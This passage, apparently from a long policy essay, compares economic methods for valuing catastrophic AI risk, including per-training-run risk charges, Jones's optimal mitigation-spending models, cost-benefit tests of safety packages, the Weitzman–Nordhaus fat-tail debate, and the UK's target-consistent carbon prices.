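The damage module could begin with deaths multiplied by the value of a statistical life, but it would have to cover events of very different sizes. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines an AI system that could cause two disasters. The probability that it kills a million people is 1 in 10,000, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is one in a million. The smaller event adds 100 expected deaths and extinction adds 8,000. At $10 million a life, the total is $81 billion, and nearly 99 percent of it comes from extinction. Analysts who left extinction out because they understood it less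 well would miss almost all of the cost.

### The formula and a worked example

Put together, the modules give the cost of one more unit of AI development:

cost = sum over all years t of (d_t × Δp_t × L_t)

For each year t, d_t is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar in that year. Δp_t is how much the extra unit changes the probability that the catastrophe happens in that year. L_t is the loss in dollars if it does.

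Economic models of AI already commonly include the main ingredient, which is the expected loss to outsiders. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which is about cyber risk, describes a planner who subtracts this loss from a firm's profit. The loss is the probability of a breach times the size of the loss times the share that outsiders bear. In the model, the firm never deploys less AI than the planner would, and often deploys more.

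The same added hazard produces a smaller Δp when the overall risk is already high, because extra danger changes the outcome only in futures where people would otherwise have survived. In Gan's model, adding 0.01 to the total hazard raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points if the overall risk is 25 percent, but by only about 0.25 points if it is 75 percent. A pessimist would therefore calculate a lower marginal cost than an optimist for the same added hazard, which is arithmetically correct but would be a strange reason to charge developers less.

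To see the formula at work, take a training run of 10^27 operations (a one followed by 27 zeros). All the inputs that follow are assumptions:

- The run adds one in a million to the chance of an event that kills 80 million people.
- Each life is worth $10 million, and the calculation leaves out all other losses.
- All the added risk falls in the first year, so there is nothing to discount.

If the event happens, the loss is 80 million times $10 million, or $800 trillion, which is several times the world's yearly output. One millionth of that is $800 million. Dividing by 10^27 operations gives $0.80 per 10^18 operations, assuming operations are the right unit and each is equally dangerous.

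Changing only the probability gives very different answers:

| Assumed increase in the chance of the event | Expected deaths | Cost of the run | Cost per 10^18 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.8 | $8 million | $0.008 |
| 1 in a million | 80 | $800 million | $0.80 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $80 billion | $80 |

Suppose the run costs $1 billion. The lowest tax rate would add less than 1 percent to that cost, which the developer would hardly notice. The middle rate would add 80 percent. At the highest rate, the tax would be 80 times the cost of the run, which would amount to a ban for almost any developer.

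The probability affects the result far more than any other input. It changes the result by a factor of 10,000 between the top and bottom rows, and people disagree about whether anyone can estimate it at all. By comparison, using the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million a life raises the middle figure from $800 million to about $1.1 billion. If the average victim lived in a country with a fifth of American income, EPA's practice of scaling the value with income would reduce the middle figure to $160 million. With 4 million deaths instead of 80 million, it would be $40 million. Spreading the added risk evenly over ten years, starting now, gives about $730 million at a 2 percent discount rate and $650 million at 5 percent.

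### What officials can do with a wide range

Even a range this wide can inform some decisions, because they need much less than a precise figure. One example is the earlier rule that costs $200 million a year in safety tests. With a possible loss of $800 trillion, the rule's benefits exceed its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of the event by more than one in 4 million. Officials can agree that the tests meet that threshold without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and expects the tests to remove a hundredth of it would see a benefit of $8 billion a year and approve the rule. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10 million would reject it however good the tests were. From the calculation, the two can at least see that their disagreement is about the size of the yearly risk.

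Pandemic researchers already work with wide ranges. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, start from Gryphon's estimate that accidents in American laboratories working on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a global pandemic each year. They double this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to cover research in other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent. Gryphon estimates that a laboratory outbreak of ordinary influenza would kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying the low ends of Gryphon's two ranges, and then the high ends, gives an expected loss from American accidents of $800 million to $800 billion a year at $10 million a life. Despite such wide ranges, as Leigh reports, Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that reducing the risk of extinction from biological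 threats can compare well with ordinary health spending.

Gan's results give a different reason for optimism. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on how much of the laboratory's computing power customers could use once the period of rapid progress ends, and the break-even point is the same whether the starting risk is 75 percent or 25 percent. A comparison like this can be made without knowing the overall level of danger. But a government that wants to tax training runs needs to estimate that level to choose between something like $0.008 and $80, and a break-even calculation doesn't provide the estimate.

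### Improving the parts separately

Supporters of a modular figure can reply that the first version only has to be good enough for others to correct, as the early carbon models were. With separate modules, biosecurity specialists could work on the pandemic route, security researchers on attacks against infrastructure, and economists on the value of the losses, all without rebuilding the rest. Farquhar and colleagues want to divide funding decisions in a similar way, with risk experts estimating the danger, scientists judging the science, and the public having a say, through its representatives, on how much the harm matters.

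There is a good case for publishing the calculation behind an AI figure as well as the total. Data exposed the Uzbekistan problem in Kotz and colleagues' climate estimate, but there would be no comparable data for checking the most important input to an AI figure, the assumed probability of catastrophe. If officials published that probability and their reasons for it, a critic could at least substitute a different one and see how the price changed.

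Separate modules don't improve at the same speed, however. The terms in the formula multiply, so a more accurate value for lost output would barely improve the result while the probability remained uncertain by a factor of thousands. Economists might spend years refining the damage and discounting modules, where they have expertise, and make the figure look more reliable without making it so. Leigh acknowledges that it is difficult to give probabilities to such events, but thinks that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would deprive people of a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss. That seems right as long as officials publish the whole range rather than a single figure like $0.80.

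The hazard module also needs information from the companies that would pay the charge. Farquhar and colleagues worry that laboratories would stop reporting accidents and near misses if each report raised their costs. One remedy they suggest is for the central assessors to ignore recent accidents when setting the price. For AI, this would discard some of the best evidence available about the probability of a catastrophe.

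## The case for valuing the whole risk

A government deciding only how much to spend on AI safety needs to know the size of the risk, how much people value avoiding it, and what share of it spending can remove. It doesn't need the hazard curve or an estimate of how much any single training run adds to the risk. Charles Jones's figure of $100,000 per person comes from the simplest calculation of this kind, and he has also built a full model around it.

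### Consumption now or survival later

In Jones's 2025 model, people divide a given income between consumption and mitigation, which means spending to reduce the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Either everyone dies or everyone lives out a normal life. Jones looks for the amount of mitigation spending, x, that maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Consumption, c, is the income left after x. Its utility, u(c), is the satisfaction people get from it. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. V is the utility of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β reduces it a little because it lies in the future.

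At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to mitigation neither gains nor loses anything:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that one more dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this first-order condition into

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

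where s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, so the left side is mitigation spending relative to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption per person, it is about 180.

For a rough answer, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that raising spending by 1 percent lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP (a country's total yearly output). He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, though he doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

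### The 15.8 percent result

The rough answer treats effectiveness as fixed, but the first dollars spent on safety should do more good than later ones. Jones therefore splits the risk into a part that no amount of money can remove and a part that shrinks as spending grows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α from the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case that fraction is half, so spending a second year's GDP would raise it to three quarters.

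The table gives the main inputs, the range Jones used for each in his simulations, and the best yearly spending, as a share of GDP, when only that input changes from its baseline value.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Best spending at a lower value | Best spending at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no mitigation | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
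| Share of risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | 5.9% (share of 20%) | 20.8% (share of 80%) |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0 to 99% | 7.2% (share of 20%) | 12.5% (share of 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

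With every input at its baseline, the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Over ten years that adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which cuts the removable risk from 0.5 percent to about 0.17 percent and the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Better safety technology can lower the best spending. If a year's GDP eliminated 80 percent of the removable risk, the best spending would fall to 12.5 percent, because a given reduction in risk would take less money.

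The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP across all the simulations, and it is at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of them. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline result to 29.5 percent. The best amount falls to zero if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent, or if either the share of the risk that can be removed or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value.

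### A problem with the units

These results are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing all the risk that spending can remove, which is half the total, would be worth only $50,000.

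The discrepancy comes from the way the model treats time. By Jones's own approximation, the best spending is zero when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. Jones puts WTP at 0.6 in the baseline, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger comes. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so mitigation looks well worth its cost.

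But T shouldn't be there. Ten years of spending buys more safety than one year at the same rate, but it also costs ten times as much, so the length of the programme should cancel out. Jones counts the extra safety but charges for only one year of lost consumption. Without T, the left side is 0.3. A year's GDP would buy safety worth about a third of a year's GDP, so the best budget would be zero in the baseline and in far more of the simulations. The rough 1.8 percent is still valid as a single payment, but spread over ten years it is only about 0.18 percent of GDP a year.

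The method still works after this correction, but the case for heavy spending now depends much more on the inputs. If the risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, with the other inputs at their baseline values, the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP a year once the cost of all ten years is counted. At a 1 percent risk, mitigation is worth starting only if spending a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 80 percent of the removable risk.

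### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The 2025 model assumes that companies will develop AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether they should, given that the technology might make everyone much richer or kill them.

In the simplest version, using advanced AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to keep going. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

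δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly risk, v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, and g is the growth rate. At the start, 1% × 6 is less than 10 percent, so people use the AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When v reaches 10, they stop.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1 (log utility) means that every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, however rich people already are. People then keep going for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent risk. With a coefficient of 3, they accept a 2 percent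 risk.

The results differ so much because a coefficient above 1 puts a ceiling on satisfaction. With a coefficient of 2, the average American already has six sevenths of the satisfaction that unlimited wealth could bring, so even extraordinary economic growth could add little more.

A small change in the yearly risk matters just as much. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, 2% × 6 exceeds 10 percent from the start, and the best choice in the model is never to use the AI, even with log utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The model is useful for showing which assumptions drive the decision, but its results aren't enough to decide whether to use the AI.

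Jones finds that greater risk aversion calls for more caution, with one important exception. If AI also leads to technologies that reduce mortality, even large risks of extinction can be worth taking, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Ignoring discounting, someone with 40 years left who could gain another 40 would increase their expected years of life by accepting any immediate risk of death below one half. People who expect AI to cure diseases can therefore accept far more risk than people who expect it only to make them richer, even if they agree about everything else.

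### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk from AI a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would accept. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) Their main case assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent and a coefficient of risk aversion of 1.5. The planner would then develop the technology only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but came later, the planner would develop it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. With log utility, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45 percent.

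The 0.28 percent depends heavily on a choice of scale. Growiec and Prettner assume that life is better than death whenever consumption exceeds a minimum level. Their published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, as if people consumed $47,000 a year and would find life worth living on anything above $1. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones, using US estimates of the value of life, gets six. The planner is so cautious largely because the model treats today's life as nearly perfect. With log utility, the same scale makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's figure.

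Using log utility, Growiec and Prettner also calculate that the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Such a large sacrifice is conceivable because consumption in this scenario grows so fast that people left with an eighth of it would be back at their starting level in about seven years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a government could spend today, before that growth has happened.

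### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package of safety measures would pass the test that US agencies already apply to rules on road safety or pollution. They don't look for an ideal budget.

The package would reduce the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It includes AI safety research, prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the combined risk at about 1.85 percent over the decade and assume that the package would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points.

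They then work out what that reduction is worth to Americans:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
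- Discounting that sum for ten years at 7 percent leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. These inputs are deliberately pessimistic. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

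Shulman and Thornley see an advantage in counting only what people themselves are willing to pay. Some philosophers argue for preventing extinction because of the vast number of people who might live in the future, but that argument could justify enormous sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. No democratic government could keep up such a policy. Policies based on cost-benefit analysis tend not to cost citizens much more than the safety is worth to them. The analysis can still include what they would pay out of concern for others. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

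### What does a dollar of safety spending buy?

Jones uses similar values of life and similar levels of risk to Shulman and Thornley, but they differ enormously on how much it costs to reduce that risk. In Jones's baseline, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points takes about a third of a year's GDP, or $9 trillion for the United States. Shulman and Thornley expect at least the same cut for $400 billion, less than a twentieth as much. The spending is an obvious bargain if Shulman and Thornley are right, but it isn't worth starting in Jones's baseline once the cost covers all ten years.

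Neither estimate rests on data. Jones picks a round number and varies it widely. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment is a reasonable way to explain a probability, but it doesn't provide evidence for the figure they chose.

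Their estimates leave room for error. Under their pessimistic assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.062 points, and their best guess is 0.5. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and pandemic defences account for most of the rest. The package could therefore be worth its cost even if the AI component achieved nothing.

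However, the AI component doesn't have to achieve much. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. Someone who thinks AI poses a real danger, and that research can reduce it at all, will probably accept that a reduction of this size is achievable. Because the most effective projects come first, the argument is good for the first $10 billion but weak for the first trillion.

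Safety measures can also reduce one another's value. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading widely, and a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation if it does, which makes the total risk 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a percentage point. Analysts who valued each measure separately and added up the results would conclude that the two together remove the whole 1 percent, when a quarter of it would remain.

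### More than one catastrophe

Adding up the benefits of preventing each disaster also gives the wrong total. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows that society can't decide which disasters to prevent by comparing each one's cost and benefit separately.

Suppose two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each would destroy half of the remaining consumption. People can prevent either one by giving up a share of their consumption both now and at that date. With risk aversion of 2 and no discounting, they would give up as much as 33 percent to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat. If the second were also coming and they couldn't prevent it, they would give up as much as 40 percent to prevent the first, because the second will leave them poorer and so make the consumption they can save more valuable. They would give up as much as 60 percent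 to prevent both, which is less than twice 40 percent because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent. Each project passes a separate test, since people would give up 40 percent to prevent either catastrophe alone. But after paying to prevent one, they would give up only 33 percent of what they have left to prevent the other, so they should prevent only one. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three catastrophes in which the best plan is to prevent the second and third but not the first, even though the first would be the best choice if society could prevent only one.

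This matters most for the largest figures. A planner who pays 87.5 percent of consumption to make AI safe has an eighth left for food, housing and protection against every other danger. As Martin and Pindyck observe, nobody can spend 110 percent of GDP on averting catastrophes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for projects that are small compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package, at about 0.14 percent of US GDP a year, is small enough, but a budget of 8 or 16 percent is too large.

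The catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck model destroy consumption but leave people alive. When disasters kill, a second threat can instead reduce the value of averting the first, because saving people from AI is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill them soon afterwards. Jones suggests including other extinction risks through β, the factor that discounts the value of future life, and expects the effect to be small as long as those risks are small.

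### Can the value of a life stretch to everyone's death?

The evidence behind the value of a statistical life comes from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year, and scaling it up in proportion to the risk soon gives impossible answers. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would have to pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk and $10 million, which few people have, to avoid certain death. Willingness to pay can't exceed what people own and can borrow, so the amount per unit of risk has to fall as the risk grows.

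Jones's full model accounts for this limit, although the $100,000 figure doesn't. As people spend more on mitigation, they consume less, and each remaining dollar becomes more valuable to them. When they spend 15.8 percent of their income on mitigation, another dollar of consumption is worth about 40 percent more to them than it was before they spent anything.

The better reply for Shulman and Thornley is that their package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the range covered by the evidence on the value of a statistical life. Governments generally choose among programmes that would each change the risk slightly, and for those the usual values are about as reliable as they are for road safety. The same values may be a poor guide to what people would pay to escape a 10 percent chance of extinction,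 but governments rarely face that choice.

The other difficulty is that extinction differs from many separate deaths. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner point out that people who care about more than themselves can partly hedge against their own death by having children, but nothing hedges against the death of everyone. A parent who turns down an expensive safety device keeps money that the children will inherit, whereas extinction leaves no heirs. Growiec and Prettner's 2026 paper also cites an argument that natural selection should make people more averse to a risk that strikes everyone together than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately.

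These arguments all suggest that the usual value of a statistical life is too low for extinction, and a selfish person has no obvious reason to use a lower one. Being killed by an engineered virus is at least as bad for the victim as being killed by a car. The usual value is therefore a fairly good minimum for small changes in risk. It leaves out whatever people would pay for humanity to continue after them.

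Actual behaviour supports a more sceptical view. At $10 million a life, a 0.3 percent mortality risk is worth $30,000 per person, but the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was only about $3,400 each. The comparison is rough, because the virus mostly killed older people and many died despite the precautions. It still suggests that voters may refuse to pay for what a cost-benefit analysis recommends. Shulman and Thornley blame a collective action problem. Someone who buys a smoke detector gets the safety, while someone who pays to make AI safer bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. If they are right, people's failure to pay individually is a reason for governments to pay, and doesn't prove that people place little value on the result.

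### Why a budget doesn't give a tax rate

Jones's first-order condition contains δ′(x), the change in risk from one more dollar of mitigation. Setting a Pigouvian tax on AI requires the change in risk from one more unit of AI. Jones's 2025 model has no such unit. In the model, income and danger arrive together, and the only choice is how much to spend on protection.

Valuing the whole risk produces a price per unit of risk. If cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans, then each one-in-a-million change is worth $646 million. A regulator who knew that a training run added one in a million to that chance could charge its developer $646 million on behalf of Americans alone. Economists can defend the dollar value reasonably well, but the regulator would still have to find out how much risk the run added.

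*The A.I. Dilemma* comes closer, because people in that model choose how much AI to use. Each extra year of use adds 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction, which at $10 million a life is a cost of $100,000 per person. But Jones assumed the 1 percentage point, and the unit being priced is a year of AI use by the whole world, which no company buys.

Jones ends the 2025 paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A government could set the rate based only on how much revenue it needs. If it wanted $100 billion a year and companies bought $500 billion of chips a year, a 20 percent tax would raise the money, provided sales held up. If sales then doubled, 10 percent would be enough, even if each chip were just as dangerous as before. A Pigouvian tax rate would stay the same in that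 case, because it depends on the harm from each chip.

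## The case for choosing a risk limit first

A marginal figure for AI and a budget for the whole risk both need a dollar value for the catastrophe. Some economists would leave that value out and have society decide how much risk to accept. Society would then find the cheapest way to stay within that limit and set the price by the cost of the last safety measure it needs. The result is called a target-consistent price. The idea grew out of a dispute about whether anyone can price a climate catastrophe.

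### Pindyck's attack on the models

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called the integrated assessment models of the time close to useless for policy. He noted that Nordhaus's 2008 model implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less, while Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government implied more than $200. If the two had swapped inputs, Nordhaus would have obtained a high figure and Stern a low one. A modeller can get almost any answer by choosing the inputs, and presenting it as computer output makes it look like a finding.

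Pindyck thought the damage functions were the worst part, because neither theory nor data determined their shape at high temperatures. Nordhaus had justified the size of the losses partly by citing a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The IPCC had taken that range from a survey of several integrated assessment models.

Even the physics leaves a wide range. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees, but warming sets off feedbacks that cause more warming. In a simple model that Pindyck discusses,

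total warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

where f is the strength of the feedbacks. If f is 0.6, the total is 3 degrees. At 0.8 it is 6 degrees, and at 0.9 it is 12. A modest uncertainty about f therefore leaves a real chance of extreme warming.

EPA's newer damage functions still barely cover catastrophes, which Pindyck considered the main driver of the social cost of carbon. The same objection would apply more strongly to an estimate for AI. In the earlier example, changing one assumed probability raised the charge on a training run from $0.008 to $80.

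Pindyck wanted experts to agree on plausible catastrophes and plausible probabilities for them, as analysts did for nuclear war during the Cold War, and to estimate what averting them would be worth. He didn't conclude that society should fix a limit, and he was open to starting with a carbon tax at the official social cost of carbon at the time ($21 or $33 a tonne).

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that choosing better inputs would not solve the problem. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected harm from a catastrophe has no upper limit if certain conditions hold, including a fat-tailed probability distribution, in which extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average.

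*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) illustrates the mechanism with a simple example. Suppose warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level, which is far harsher than the usual models assume. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth (1 + T)² times as much to people as it is today. At 10 degrees, people have one eleventh of today's consumption and value an extra dollar 121 times as highly.

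Two distributions for warming can give nearly the same chance of exceeding 4.5 degrees but different chances of much greater warming. For example, the chance of exceeding T degrees could be e^(−T/2) in a thin-tailed distribution and (1 + T)^(−4/3) in a fat-tailed one.

| Warming | Value of an extra dollar | Chance of exceeding it, thin tail | Chance of exceeding it, fat tail | Value × chance, thin tail | Value × chance, fat tail |
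|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 degrees | 30 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 degrees | 121 | 0.67% | 4.1% | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 20 degrees | 441 | 0.0045% | 1.7% | 0.02 | 7.6 |

With the thin tail, the chance shrinks much faster than the value grows, so the worst cases hardly matter. With the fat tail, the product is

(1 + T)² × (1 + T)^(−4/3) = (1 + T)^(2/3)

which keeps rising however far out one looks. Averaged over all possible temperatures, a dollar that people were certain to have in the future would be worth $13 today under the thin tail, leaving out discounting and economic growth. Under the fat tail the average is infinite. Taken literally, society should give up nearly all its income to reduce warming slightly.

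Pindyck's example assumes the fat tail, while Weitzman derived it from the limits of experience. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width is unknown and has to be estimated from past observations. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability that log consumption falls by a very large amount z shrinks roughly like 1/z^m, where m grows with the amount of data. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of an extra dollar grows like e^(2z). An exponential eventually overtakes any power, so no finite amount of data keeps the expected value of an extra dollar finite. Disasters are rare, and people learn little about them from observing ordinary years.

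### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepted the mathematics but thought the conditions were special. He pointed out that a fat tail makes the average infinite only if the value of an extra dollar also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and rises fast enough to outweigh the falling probability. In the example above, lowering risk aversion from 2 to 1 reduces the fat-tailed average from infinity to 4.

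Nordhaus also used the example of an asteroid to argue against the assumption of unlimited value. Suppose that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay that much to avoid any chance of a collision, even one in a number with a million zeros, but no society does this or should.

Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in historical falls in output per person, measured over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were uncomfortably common, at 1.1 percent of the observations. But the tail was thin enough that expected harm would be infinite only if risk aversion were about 4 or more, which he considered higher than people normally show.

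This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70 percent, the estimated tail was fatter, although the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. With that tail, a risk aversion of about 3.4 would be enough by Nordhaus's formula, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck takes from the economics literature. The record also contains no case in which every country collapsed together, and a country that collapses alone can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid.

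### What a cap on the loss changes

The usual remedy is to cap the loss. Zero consumption means death, and people treat death as extremely bad but not infinitely so. Weitzman himself did this by setting a floor under consumption, based on the value of a statistical life. The floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption if a life is worth 100 years of consumption, and about 0.1 percent if the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person.

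Putting these floors into Pindyck's example makes every result finite. Under the fat tail, a guaranteed future dollar is worth $63 with the higher floor and $298 with the lower one. Under the thin tail, it is worth $13 with either floor. If the cap applies from 10 degrees of warming, the two tails give almost the same value, about $13. If it applies from 5 degrees, the thin tail gives the higher value. Pindyck concluded that whether a tail is fat or thin doesn't determine policy by itself, since the cap matters as much.

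Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that removing the infinity doesn't solve the practical problem, because the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the cap, and nobody has good evidence for where it should go. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis but admit that it can't give robust answers in such cases.

Only Weitzman's weaker claim carries over to AI. The death toll of an AI catastrophe can't exceed the number of people alive. At $10 million each, eight billion deaths are a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is finite unless analysts also count an unlimited number of future people. But the estimate is still an assumed probability multiplied by an assumed value for the survival of humanity. Nordhaus ended his paper by naming "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids as a tail event that deserved attention.

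A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, applies Weitzman's reasoning to AI. It argues that even a small chance of an irreversible global disaster justifies a strong policy, and that AI is more urgent than climate change because the danger may be only years away. That is a reasonable case for acting, but the article doesn't specify how much to do or propose a limit on the risk.

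*The Social Cost of Carbon, Humility, and Overlapping Consensus on Climate Policy* (Budolfson 2023) proposes a different answer to uncertain damages, in which governments keep the social cost of carbon but set the emissions tax low enough to be, say, 95 percent confident that the true cost is higher. People who disagree about the best tax could still agree that this one is an improvement. Such a tax could be substantial for carbon, but it might be close to zero for AI, because some experts think a given training run adds negligible risk.

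### Working back from a target

The United Kingdom has used a target-consistent price since July 2009, when the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) replaced its earlier official value, the shadow price of carbon. That value was based on damage estimates from the Stern review, and *Out of the Shadows* (Stanton and Ackerman, 2008) gives it as £25 a tonne. DECC's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) bases the new values on what the country would have to spend to meet specific emissions targets.

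Officials rank the ways of cutting emissions from lowest to highest cost per tonne, then count the cuts in that order until they add up to the target. The cost per tonne of the last cut needed becomes the carbon value. A stricter target requires more expensive cuts, so the value rises. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025), the government still works this way, partly because damage estimates are so uncertain.

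For 2020, the department set a value of £25 a tonne for emissions inside the European trading scheme and £60 for those outside it. A tonne does the same harm in either group, but the values differed because each group had its own target. The values also change when the legal target changes. After Parliament adopted a net-zero target in 2019, officials raised the central value for 2020 to £241, although the science of climate damage had not changed nearly that much.

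The outside economists who reviewed the 2009 change disagreed about what the new carbon value meant. Watkiss (2009), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation*, thought the change was pragmatic because Parliament hadn't derived its targets from damages, so a damage-based value could easily lead the country to miss or overshoot them. Helm (2009), in *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, agreed that the method was right for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but said the social cost of carbon was still relevant to whether the policy was efficient. Hamilton (2009), in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, was harsher, and considered an appraisal without the social cost of carbon closer to financial analysis than to economics.

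Stern and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have made the most prominent case for the method. They argue that the damage models handle extreme risks badly, and that governments have already agreed, in the Paris Agreement, on how much warming to tolerate. They conclude that economists should work out how to meet that goal cheaply. A commission they chaired in 2017 put the carbon price consistent with the goal at $40 to $80 a tonne by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030. They don't expect the price to be enough by itself, because other market failures, such as too little investment in research, need their own policies.

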